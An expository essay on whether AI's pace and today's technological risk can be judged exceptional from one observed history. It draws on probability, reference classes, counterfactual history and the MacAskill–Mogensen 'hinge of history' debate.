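# Judging whether present technological risk is exceptional when only one history can be observed

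## One observed history and three meanings of "exceptional"

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that it is advancing unusually fast and that the present is unusually dangerous. Both claims are comparisons, but speakers rarely say what they are comparing against. "Unusually fast" may mean faster than AI advanced ten years ago, or faster than electricity spread. Often it means faster than AI would have advanced if laboratories had held back or if the right computer chips had arrived two decades later.

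That last comparison is difficult because the world has gone forward only once from any given date. The *observed history* is the one sequence of events that took place and left records. A *counterfactual history* is a sequence that could have followed from a stated *starting point* but did not. A starting point is a date plus the facts held fixed at that date. Philosophers, statisticians, historians and safety engineers have all tried to infer something about counterfactual histories from the observed one. Some reason from prior probabilities or from the fact of survival alone. Others count wars and accidents, study disasters that nearly happened, look for processes that ran more than once, simulate alternatives, or check what forecasters said in advance.

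### Compared with what

*Exceptional* here means unusual relative to a named comparison. Three comparisons matter, and they can give different answers about the same facts.

Comparison with the past is the easiest to check, for example by asking whether AI improved more over the last few years than over the few before. Most published trend figures for AI address this question, and they need only a measure that keeps its meaning over the whole period. However, comparing absolute gains can mislead. Under steady exponential growth, a quantity that doubles every year gains more in the latest year than in all earlier years combined, so each year's gain is a record even though the growth rate never changes.

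Comparison with other technologies takes more judgement. Steam engines, electric power, nuclear weapons and the internet had different uses and left different statistics, so someone has to choose a common measure and decide which year of electrification corresponds to which year of AI. There are also few cases to compare. AI could be developing faster than it did before and still be developing at an ordinary pace for a young technology.

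"Exceptional" can also mean rare among the histories that could have followed from the same starting point. For example, we could start from the world as it stood in January 2012 and let everything after that vary, including elections, wars, funding and which experiment worked first. The pace of AI would be exceptional if AI got as far as it has now in only a small share of those histories. We can't find that share in historical records. It also depends on the starting date, so a claim that the pace is exceptional in this sense is indefinite without one. Today's pace might look like a fluke from 1900, before the transistor, but close to inevitable from 2020, when the chips, the data and the main methods were already in place.

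Likewise, the present could be safer than the early 1960s and still be more dangerous than most of the alternative presents that might have followed from 1945.

### Pace, risk and outcome

Rapid progress in a technology carries little risk if the technology does little harm or if safeguards improve along with it, and a slowly improving technology can still be very risky. A trend line showing that AI is improving quickly is therefore not enough to show that AI is dangerous. That conclusion needs a further argument, which may be a good one, such as that testers have less time with each system before the next one replaces it.

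*Risk* also differs from harm. Risk is the probability that a harmful outcome will occur over a stated period, whereas harm is the outcome itself. A person who plays one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver runs a risk of one in six, and surviving does not make that risk any smaller. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later dangers and make riskier decisions. It is also a mistake to conclude from a disaster that the risk beforehand was high, because one-in-a-thousand events do sometimes happen.

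The risk under that definition depends heavily on the stated period. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 55% over eighty years.

### One draw

One way to picture the problem is as a probability distribution over all the histories possible from some starting point. Only one of these histories happens. The risk of a catastrophe is then the total probability of the histories that contain it. The observed pace of AI is exceptional, relative to that starting point, if histories with a pace at least that fast have a low total probability.

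A single draw from the distribution rules out any account on which the observed history was impossible, and it counts against accounts on which that history was very unlikely. But a claim of exceptionality is about the spread of the distribution, which one draw cannot give on its own. The usual formula for estimating a variance from a sample divides by the number of observations minus one, which is zero when there is only one observation.

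The standard way to get data from a single history is to divide it into shorter periods. Eighty years can be treated as eighty observations if the years are similar enough. But that assumption is hard to justify when the claim being tested is that recent years are different.

### Priors, reference classes and likelihood ratios

With so little data, conclusions depend heavily on what people believed beforehand. A *prior probability* is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence. It often comes from a *reference class*, a set of cases they consider similar enough to supply a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in those cases. The choice of class can determine the conclusion before anyone looks at the evidence. If AI is classed with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the base rate for human extinction is zero, but extinctions are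 common among cases where a more capable species entered the territory of less capable ones.

Membership in a reference class can be a matter of degree. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Learning What is Similar*, model people who estimate the chance of an event from past occurrences and give more weight to more similar cases. A made-up example shows how much the weights can change the estimate when the historical facts stay the same. Suppose we compare a new technology with four earlier ones, one of which led to a particular harm. With equal weights, the estimated chance that the new technology will lead to the same harm is 25%. If the harmful case counts three times as much as each of the others, the estimate is 50%, and if it counts a third as much, the estimate is 10%.

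People in the model also learn from experience which similarities matter, a process that Argenziano and Gilboa call "second-order induction". A single precedent can therefore change beliefs both by raising the frequency of the event above zero and by changing the weight given to every other case. The theory describes how people form expectations, but the weights they learn may not be correct. Getting the weights right is harder for AI, because there is no earlier series of transitions to advanced AI to learn them from.

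Evidence then acts on the prior through the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes's rule, in its form for odds, is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves opinion exactly where it was. A ratio of 100 will move almost anybody.

### What a quiet record can tell

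Nuclear war is a convenient example. Nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, roughly eighty years ago. Suppose the chance of a wartime detonation is the same number *p* every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The probability of *n* years in a row without a detonation is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The three yearly rates below are assumptions chosen for the arithmetic, not estimates from any study.

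| Assumed yearly chance | Probability of 80 quiet years | Probability of 5 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 3% | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The eighty-year record favours the 0.1% rate over the 1% rate only weakly, by a likelihood ratio of about 2. It favours 1% over 3% by about 5, and 0.1% over 3% by a little more than 10. Someone who initially considered the three rates equally likely would end with 63% on the lowest, 31% on the middle one and 6% on the highest. The record is therefore informative, but it doesn't rule out any of these yearly rates, which span a thirtyfold range. Someone who started at ten to one in favour of 3% over 0.1% would end at roughly even odds.

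Five years provide far less evidence. If the yearly chance of a detonation was 1% and stayed there, the probability of five quiet years is 0.95. If it jumped to 3% at the start of those years, the probability is 0.86, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Someone who thought a jump as likely as not would lower their probability of a jump from 50% to 47%. Reaching a ratio of ten to one against the higher rate would take about 113 quiet years. Even a detonation within the five years would favour the higher rate by only about three to one.

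The lack of recent accidents is therefore almost no evidence that the danger is unchanged. The record cannot show that the danger has recently risen either, so people who claim it has need other evidence, such as how the systems work or how often operators caught an error late.

Assuming a constant rate also hides how the risk may have varied over time. Eighty years at a constant 1% annual risk have a 0.45 chance of passing without a catastrophe, while eight years at 10% and seventy-two at zero have a 0.43 chance. The record therefore does not distinguish a steady low risk from a few high-risk years in an otherwise safe period, so it gives little help in judging whether the present is one of those high-risk years.

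Even with a larger sample, we might be unable to estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) studies the "missing mass", the probability that the next observation will be of a kind absent from the sample. It proves that no method can learn this probability to within a given relative error for every possible distribution without further assumptions about the distribution's structure. Relative error matters for rare disasters because a 3% risk is thirty times a 0.1% risk, even though the two differ by less than three percentage points. The result holds even with many independent draws from a fixed distribution, which history does not provide.

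The probability of an unprecedented event can still be estimated, but the result means that the estimate has to rest partly on an assumption. One helpful assumption is that the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that unusual outcomes hold a fair share of the total probability. Rare events already seen then give information about rare events not yet seen. It is therefore useful to examine the assumption behind any probability given for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

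### Claims about causes

Many claims about AI also name a cause, for example that competition between laboratories has raised the risk or that export controls on chips have slowed progress. The effect of a cause is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, all else starting out the same. Only one of these outcomes ever occurs. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and no amount of data about the outcome that did occur can solve it.

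In a randomised trial, researchers assign a few thousand patients to a drug or a placebo by chance, then use the average result in the placebo group to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug. Even then, they don't learn what the drug did for any particular patient. The history of AI is like a single patient, with no placebo group. An analyst who wants to know what would have happened otherwise has to estimate it from another country, an earlier decade or a model, and then justify that choice.

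Causal claims about risk are even harder to assess. To test whether export controls slowed progress, we can at least measure the progress that actually occurred. But if the claim is that competition raised the probability of a disaster, we can't observe that probability either with or without competition, because history shows only whether a disaster happened.

### Learning from one case, or none

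Organizations often face a small version of this problem. An army may go decades between wars, and a company may only ever make one large acquisition. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked what organizations do when "history is not generous with experience". The "or fewer" in the title refers to events that an organization must prepare for but has never experienced.

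March and colleagues describe two strategies. An organization can experience an event more richly, or it can simulate experience it did not have. Richer experience includes looking for more than one interpretation of what happened and using the event to discover or revise what the organization wants. Simulation covers near-events, which almost took place, and hypothetical histories, which people construct from what they know of the process.

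Close study of one event can show how it came about: how many safeguards failed, whether the last one held by design or by luck, and who nearly decided otherwise. But it doesn't provide a second draw from the distribution over histories. Simulation does provide more draws, but they are only as good as the simulators' understanding of the process, so an organization that misunderstands its own reactor will simulate the wrong accidents.

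The line between what happened and what did not is also blurry, because an event that never occurred can affect the observed history if people prepared for it. *Near-Histories and Strategy Emergence* (Lamberg, Vaara and colleagues, 2025) examines two episodes at the phone maker Nokia in which an expected strategic move never happened, but the expectation alone had large consequences for the company's strategy.

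March and colleagues judge lessons drawn in these ways by their reliability and validity. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* (Rerup and Zbaracki, 2021) defines learning as valid to the extent that people can use it for understanding, prediction and control, and as reliable to the extent that the understanding is public, stable and shared. Learning can have either quality without the other. A whole industry may agree on a wrong account of an accident and teach it for twenty years, while a single engineer has the right explanation and persuades nobody. Agreement about how dangerous AI is would count as reliability in this sense, but would not establish validity.

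March and colleagues say that the methods they describe guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge, nor even that the organization survives. *Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) distinguishes two views of rare events. One treats them as probability estimates, usually calculated from frequency, and the other treats them as occasions for making sense of something unique. The quiet-years calculation fits the first view and most of what organizations do after a shock fits the second, which may be why statisticians and accident investigators so often misunderstand each other.

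*Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* (2009) lists wishful thinking, biased probabilities, reliance on prior beliefs and playing to an audience among people's responses to the uncertainty that rare events create. Unlike the others, reliance on prior beliefs is partly correct. When the likelihood ratio is near 1, people should keep roughly the beliefs they had, according to Bayes's rule. Two careful observers with different priors can therefore watch the same five quiet years and still disagree without either having miscalculated.

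Interests also affect what people learn from an event. Rerup and Zbaracki followed four parties that drew lessons from the 1994 sinking of the ferry *Estonia*, and found that politics shaped what each learned. Sometimes the new knowledge was both valid and reliable, but more often it was only partly so, with different parties taking up different aspects of the disaster. Rerup and Zbaracki do not treat this as failure, because in their model conflict over what an event meant is essential to learning from it. They built that model from this one shipwreck.

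## Whether claims about histories that never happened can be tested

Suppose someone claims that AI has advanced faster than it would have in most of the histories that could have followed from January 2012. All but one of those histories are imaginary. Before testing the claim, we need to know what "could have" means. Philosophers give two accounts of it, and "most" has a meaning under only one of them.

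### Nearby worlds and past chances

The better-known account comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973). Lewis used the idea of possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything might have gone. He held that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C resembles the actual world more closely than any world with A but without C. The philosopher Daniel Nolan, in *The Possibilities of History*, gives the example that Abraham Lincoln would still have been president in June 1865 if John Wilkes Booth had failed to kill him that April. To check this, we consider worlds that match ours up to April and in which Booth fails with as little other change as possible. Lincoln is still president that June in all the closest ones.

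Nolan, following Lewis, points out that this method soon stops giving answers. Had Lincoln lived, no particular person would have been president in 1990, because the president differs among many equally close worlds. Other claims are still true because they hold in all the close worlds. For instance, a North Korean nuclear strike on South Korea in 2013 would have brought international condemnation, whatever the details.

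Closeness ranks possible worlds but does not measure how probable they are. Nolan shows the difference with two coins. One head and one tail is more probable than two heads (twice as probable, if the coins are fair), yet it sounds odd to call two heads the more remote possibility. Every world is also closest to itself, so a ranking by closeness to our history puts our history first, however strange it was. We can use Lewis's account to ask whether a particular change would have slowed AI down, but not to show that our history is unusual.

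The other account uses objective chance. At a past date several continuations were open, each with some probability. The earlier picture of history as one draw from a distribution relies on this account. On it, "most histories" means histories that together hold most of the probability. The phrase can't mean a majority by number, because there may be infinitely many possible histories. Nolan adds that the most interesting chances concern possibilities still open at a given stage. If we want the chance that crusaders would retake Jerusalem after 1250, worlds that differ significantly from ours before 1250 are of little interest.

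Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, calls an alternative historically possible if our description of the past, together with our background knowledge, does not rule it out. Julius Caesar wearing a watch would break no law of physics, but what we know about ancient Rome rules it out. Alternatives can be possible in this sense even if the laws of nature and the complete state of the world in 2012 settled everything that followed, so that the observed history had a probability of 1 given that state. This is because, as Bouterse explains, historians never hold a complete state fixed. The description "Someone tried to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914" fits many detailed states of the world, and in some of them he survives.

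This account makes sense of alternative histories even in a deterministic world, but it doesn't settle their probabilities, which depend on how much weight we give each detailed state that fits the description. For a tossed coin the choice of weights hardly matters, because almost any smooth spread over the initial speed and spin gives heads a probability of about one half. We have no comparable result for the history of a technology.

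### Contingency and convergence

A fast pace is only surprising if slower ones were likely, so we also need to know how much the alternative histories vary. Yemima Ben-Menahem, in *Historical contingency* (1997), calls an outcome contingent to the extent that a small change in initial conditions would have led to a different kind of outcome. An outcome is necessary to the extent that many different earlier conditions lead to the same kind of outcome, which is also called convergence. Maar (2014), in *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, gives death as an extreme case of necessity, because every possible course of a life ends in it.

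Contingent events still have causes. The slightest push can change which way a pencil balanced on its point falls, even if physics fully determines where it lands. Bouterse makes the same point with two sets of deterministic timelines, one that starts from similar conditions and diverges, and another that starts from different conditions and converges.

Maar compares two cases from the literature on alternative history. Diane Kunz concluded that the United States would probably have taken over the war in Vietnam even if John F. Kennedy had lived and won the 1964 election. Shortly before his death, Kennedy was considering withdrawing some troops because his advisers thought the existing level of aid was enough, but within months they had realised how badly things were going. Mark Almond argued that the Soviet Union would have lasted longer under a more cynical leader than Mikhail Gorbachev.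 If both are right, the American war was fairly necessary, while the timing of the Soviet collapse was highly contingent.

The answer also depends on how we describe the outcome. "A major European war in the early twentieth century" could have come about in more ways than "a war that began in the summer of 1914", so it was less contingent. Likewise, "computers that write fluent text" is a broader description than "the chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022". Ben-Menahem (2016) holds in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* that counterfactual claims are sensitive to description but that evidence can still confirm or disconfirm them once the description is settled.

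If most of the ways AI could have developed from 2012 lead to roughly the pace we observed, that pace is ordinary. If they lead to very different paces, the observed one could fall anywhere in a wide range, including the middle. Evidence that the history of AI depended on a few lucky accidents therefore does not show that its pace is exceptional, because other histories would have had their own lucky accidents. In a few fields, researchers can measure the range of outcomes by running a process many times, but nobody can do that with the history of a technology.

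### Objections from historians, and six criteria

Many historians doubt that anyone can know how widely the possible alternative histories vary. E. H. Carr, who wrote *What Is History?* (1961), dismissed counterfactual questions as a "parlour game". One popular example was the claim that Mark Antony would not have fallen in love and lost his life if Cleopatra's nose had been longer. According to Maar, Carr thought this claim had little value because we cannot assess whether it is true. Richard Evans, in *Altered Pasts* (2013), gives counterfactuals only a marginal place in historical work. Rebecca Onion, in *What if historians started taking the what if seriously*, attributes such views to a professional worry. Historians judge one another by how they use sources, she explains, and counterfactual speculation is not constrained by evidence.

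A counterfactual story becomes less likely with each uncertain step it adds. If each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, a five-step story has a 33% chance and a ten-step story has an 11% chance. Maar also quotes Ondrej Sládek's observation that counterfactual historians reject determinism, yet in many of their stories a single changed circumstance determines all later history.

The usual reply is that historians who make causal claims are already committed to counterfactuals. In a forecasting class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock credited the economic historian Robert Fogel with recognising this, and called Carr's approach "almost a prescription for hindsight bias".

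Evans accepts that causal claims imply counterfactuals, but he thinks historians establish the causes first and then infer the counterfactuals from them. Nolan doubts that the reasoning runs in only one direction. He argues that if nobody ever reasoned from counterfactuals to causes, it would be hard to explain why we have such "if … then …" claims at all. He concedes that settling the matter might take a careful study of how historians reason. He and Evans agree that long, detailed alternative histories are marginal to good historical work, so much of their dispute is about short-range counterfactuals.

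Evidence can help test short-range claims. Maar describes how Giselle Byrnes compared four possible outcomes for New Zealand if Britain and the Maori chiefs had not signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. She thought a British invasion unlikely because economic reports showed that the Crown could not afford one, and she found too little evidence that France or the United States wanted or was able to control large areas. She thought a patchwork of British and Maori territory most likely, partly because William Hobson, who negotiated the treaty, had proposed something similar in 1837. All of this evidence comes from the observed history, and it narrows the options but doesn't establish a probability for any of them.

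In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such arguments. The Kennedy case shows how each one works.

1. Clarity. The writer states exactly what changes and which outcome the change is supposed to affect. "If Kennedy had lived" could mean that nobody shot at him or that he survived with severe injuries.
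2. Logical consistency. The writer spells out the principles that connect the change to the outcome, and these have to be compatible with one another and with the change. If Kennedy lives because the police uncovered a large conspiracy, the story can't also assume an ordinary election in 1964.
3. Historical consistency, also known as the minimal-rewrite rule. The change should disturb as few well-established facts as possible. A bullet that misses by a few inches disturbs very little, whereas a Kennedy with no interest in containing communism is a different man with a different career.
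4. Theoretical consistency. The connecting principles should agree with well-established theory, for example about how presidents respond to the prospect of an election.
5. Statistical consistency. They should also agree with well-established statistical patterns, such as how often governments leave wars they are losing.
6. Projectability. The connecting principles should have consequences that we can check against other real events. If the argument assumes that Kennedy did what his military advisers recommended, it has trouble with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he rejected the air strikes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted.

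Projectability is the closest of the six criteria to an ordinary empirical test, because the observed history can count against a principle even though it contains no example of the alternative outcome. The criteria are better at eliminating bad arguments than at measuring good ones, because two incompatible stories can both meet all six, and the criteria do not give a probability for either.

### How experts judge the alternatives

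People apply the criteria, and knowing the outcome affects their judgement. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not learn the outcome put the probability of a British victory at about 34% on average. Students told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Groups told that the war had ended in one of the other ways also rated that outcome as more probable than the students who were told nothing.

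Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics judge close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that an event nearly went another way. These experts were more likely to reject close calls if they preferred explanations that left nothing unresolved and were strongly committed to a covering law, a general rule that makes an event look expected, such as "nuclear deterrence prevents war between great powers".

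Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments, including one on the Cuban missile crisis. They asked experts how likely a peaceful ending had been at successive points in the crisis, and how likely the more violent endings had been as a group. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and their total was only slightly higher. But when experts judged six kinds of violent ending separately, those probabilities and the probability of peace added up to well over 1. The same thing happened when experts judged the rise of the West and its alternatives over several centuries. Imagining alternatives in detail made experts less inclined to favor the actual outcome, but it also led them to give probabilities that totaled more than 1.

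Experts can make two kinds of error when they judge how AI might have gone. A researcher who thinks that growing computing power explains nearly all progress will tend to dismiss too readily any story in which AI would have developed very differently without one paper. Someone who has just worked through a dozen such stories will tend to believe too many of them. Checking that the probabilities add up to 1 catches only the second error.

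### If the transformer had not appeared in 2017

The transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017 in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. People sometimes ask whether AI would be less advanced today if they had not published it.

As it stands, the question fails the clarity criterion because it could refer to several different histories. Google might have invented the transformer and kept it secret, in which case its own progress could have continued while everyone else's slowed. The eight researchers might never have worked together, or the whole field might have missed the idea for a decade. "Less advanced" also needs a measure, such as the score of the best public system on a fixed test in a given month.

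Imagining a decade without the transformer requires changing far more of the actual history than imagining a delay of a year or two, because other people were close to the idea. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already described attention, a method for giving more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the next one. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook released a translation system that used attention and, like the transformer, did without the slow word-by-word processing of earlier networks. Many laboratories could also have obtained the necessary equipment, since the largest model in the transformer paper took three and a half days to train on eight chips.

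Other parts of the answer depend on measurements. Suppose an older design needs *k* times as much computation as a transformer to reach the same performance, and that the computation available to laboratories grows by a factor of *g* each year. If nobody ever found the transformer, AI would lag behind by this many years:

lag = ln *k* / ln *g*

With made-up values of *k* = 10 and *g* = 4, the lag is 1.7 years, and raising *k* to 100 increases it to 3.3 years. Researchers can estimate *k* today by training older designs on modern chips and data, which is the kind of check that projectability requires. They should do this at several model sizes, because the formula assumes that the transformer's advantage stays the same as models grow. If the advantage increases with size, the lag does too.

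We can observe *g* only in the history where the transformer existed. Impressive language models attracted a great deal of investment, and weaker ones might have attracted less. If computation had only doubled each year, the lag for *k* = 10 would be 3.3 years, in addition to any delay caused by the slower growth itself. No experiment can show how investors would have reacted to products they never saw. We also can't observe how long another team would have taken to find the same design, although historians could look for unfinished projects, rejected papers and internal memos from 2017 and 2018.

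The answer depends on the starting point. If we start at the beginning of 2017, the chips, the data and the idea of attention already exist, and the histories with and without the paper are otherwise nearly the same. The most plausible answer then seems to be a delay of a few years at most.

If we start in 2012, more can vary. Neural networks had just won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but no one had yet applied attention to translation, and large companies were only beginning to hire in the field. In some of the histories without a transformer in 2017, the paper is missing because the whole field developed more slowly.

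Starting the comparison in 1950 would reveal little about the paper's own effect. Engineers had invented the transistor by then but not the integrated circuit. Very few of the histories still possible at that point would contain this design in this particular year, and those that did would also contain cheap computing, the internet and a large research community. Comparing them with the rest would credit the paper with the effects of everything it depended on. A late starting point is therefore better for isolating the effect of one event. Starting early is more useful for asking how surprising it is that AI has come this far at all, but the answer depends on many more guesses.

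Bouterse makes a similar point about science in general. Someone who believes that science is contingent should think that its content in 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because by 2015 many paths once open had not been taken. Someone who believes in convergence would say that few of the paths open in 1915 led to a science very different from today's.

### Choosing among real cases

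We could avoid imaginary histories by using real cases. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) describes two ways to test a causal claim when there are few cases. Researchers can imagine the same case without the supposed cause, or they can look for actual cases that resemble it but lack the cause. Comparisons with AI's past and with other technologies use actual cases, so they have real data, but someone must decide which cases are similar enough.

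Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn observed in the nineteenth century that any individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. A fifty-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and each has a different death rate. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That works well for life insurance, but classes that include AI have too few members for reliable statistics once they are narrowed even slightly. The narrowest class contains only one case, AI as it has actually developed.

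Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem arise not only for people who define probability as frequency but also for the other main interpretations, including those that treat it as a physical tendency or as a degree of belief. He recommends treating conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. On that view, "the" probability that AI will advance this fast is incomplete without a condition, just as the distance to Paris is incomplete without saying from where. Specifying a starting point for the alternative histories supplies part of the condition, as does specifying a reference class, but someone who has to make a decision still needs to know which condition to use.

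Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when someone is predicting many individual outcomes at once, as a hospital might for its patients. The same tools cannot solve the problem for a single case, such as the development of AI.

Even comparing AI with its own past requires choosing a period. Recent progress may look extraordinary against the whole period since the 1950s, which includes two long slumps in funding, but ordinary against the years since 2012. Someone who prefers the longer period should explain why the slumps are relevant to a field that now has enormous revenues, and someone who prefers the shorter one should explain why funding could not collapse again. To compare AI with other technologies, they would have to explain why the class includes aircraft but not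 programming languages, preferably before looking up how fast either improved.

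## Prior probabilities and the claim that our time is special

A more abstract approach avoids choosing between aircraft and programming languages. It compares the present with every other period of human history, including future ones, and starts from the probability that any given period is the special one. If that probability is tiny, we need very strong evidence to believe that ours is the special one.

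The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history" but gave hardly any argument for it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) made the claim precise enough to assess and concluded that it is probably false.

### Influence and danger

MacAskill measures a time's influence as the good a person could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly then, rather than investing it. He wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should give their money away now or save it. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so giving now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good. His version of the hinge claim is that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, say in the top million out of an astronomically large number.

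A dangerous time need not be influential in this sense. If a large asteroid had been heading for Earth in 1600, the danger would have been extreme, but nobody could have known about it or used money to reduce it. The present could also be dangerous without being the most influential time if the danger is greater in 2300 and people then know more about how to reduce it.

MacAskill describes two worldviews that would support the hinge claim. On the "time of perils" view, humanity has recently acquired the power to destroy itself and will become much safer within a few centuries if it survives. On the "value lock-in" view, people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever controls it fix their values for the rest of history. He associates the lock-in view with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect that technology to be AI more intelligent than humans.

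### A very low starting point

MacAskill's main argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of the relevant group. Before you consider any evidence, your chance of being among the 100 funniest of Scotland's 5.4 million people is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles even a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, that chance could be one in a million trillion.

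Raising the probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million. MacAskill says that a ratio of 100 counts as decisive, and that a randomised trial that barely reaches statistical significance gives a ratio of around 3. The arguments for the two worldviews are informal, and he sees no reason to give them much more weight than a trial like that.

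Low priors are often easy to overcome, though. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet one look at the cards convinces us of the order. MacAskill replies that the hinge claim is more like a pack dealt in perfect order, which would make us suspect that nobody had shuffled it. He suspects that people who conclude they live at the most important time ever have made a mistake in their reasoning. Current events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want more action to prevent extinction have a motive to exaggerate. The Qin philosopher Li Si made a similar claim in the third century BC, when he urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

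We can illustrate the strength of this reply with made-up numbers. Suppose such arguments would certainly convince us if the claim were true, and would convince us 1% of the time if it were false. Our being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 100, however compelling the arguments feel, and raises a prior of one in a hundred million to only one in a million.

MacAskill also gives an inductive argument that does not depend on the prior. People's influence has grown over the centuries, mainly because they have learned more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out the idea of nuclear winter. Since knowledge should keep growing, later people should be able to do more good with our money than we can.

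The rise in influence between 1600 and today hardly helps us judge whether the rise will continue for millennia or end soon, because we would be about equally likely to see it in either case. Even if extinction or lock-in were fifty years away, influence would still have risen over that period.

MacAskill accepts that some facts support the hinge claim, and he thinks the strongest is the speed of economic and technological growth. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which can't last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Periods of fast growth must therefore be rare, and we live in one. If the future depends on a few critical technologies, people are also more likely to discover one when technology is advancing quickly.

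He concludes that someone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000-year period that includes our century. Dividing that 10% evenly among the period's hundred centuries gives ours 0.1%. If humanity lasts a billion years, a uniform prior gives each century only one chance in ten million, so one fact about growth can raise the probability ten-thousandfold. MacAskill still objects that this fact does not favour our century over the next few. He adds that rapid change makes long-term plans unreliable, which could reduce our influence.

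### Mogensen's reply

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's, which was about humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will come after us. Anyone who knew that this version was true would know that extinction was not coming soon, and so would have no reason to work on preventing it.

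Mogensen repairs the claim by saying only that the *expected* number of people is astronomical, which leaves room for a serious chance of early extinction. Let *N* be the number of present and future people, in millions. Under the self-sampling assumption, your chance of being in the top million is 1/*N* for any given *N*. Your overall chance is E(1/*N*), the average of 1/*N* over the possible values of *N*, weighted by their probabilities. This can be very different from 1/E(*N*), which uses the average population. If *N* is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000, E(1/*N*) is about 50%, while 1/E(*N*) is about 0.2%.

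Mogensen then supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. This possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700 to the prior, or about one in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

The mathematics is correct, but it helps Parfit less than one might expect from the thirteen orders of magnitude. Raising a probability of one in 77,000 to one in ten still takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8,500. Almost all of the added probability comes from histories in which humanity ends with us, so anyone confident of a long future would still have a prior as low as MacAskill's.

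The result also depends on whether we count individuals or generations. If we count generations, the same assumption makes it at least 10% likely that ours is the most influential from now on, because the last generation has no successors to compare it with. To set a prior for how special our time is, we therefore have to estimate how likely we are to go extinct soon, which is much of what people disagree about.

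MacAskill could try to lower the prior again by including people who lived before us. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the chance of being among the million most influential people of all time is at most one in 100,000. Mogensen answers that a choice between spending and saving depends only on how our influence compares with that of future people. MacAskill also believes that we are more influential than anyone before us, so he can't use the past to argue that our influence is ordinary.

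Mogensen finds the inductive argument puzzling because earlier people can affect everything that later people do. Influence can grow over time only because MacAskill's definition leaves out investment, and it is unclear what counts as investment. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting other altruists as investment, yet he suggests that someone who shaped religious institutions in 1600 might have had a great deal of direct influence. The returns to investment may also have grown. If they had always matched the returns to direct spending, the rising trend would give no reason to save. Mogensen's objection is hard to answer without a clearer definition of investment.

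### How much depends on the choice of prior

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to MacAskill's prior when an early version of the argument appeared online. An early extinction or lock-in rules out a later one, so Ord thinks the prior should favour earlier periods. He proposed a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for an unknown probability. After *n* periods without the event, this prior gives a chance of 1/(2*n* + 2) that it happens in the next period.

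For 2,000 centuries of human history, this prior gives a chance of about 0.025% that the event happens in the next century. If we count people instead of centuries, the chance rises to just under 5%, assuming that 100 billion people have lived so far and another 10 billion are born over the next century.

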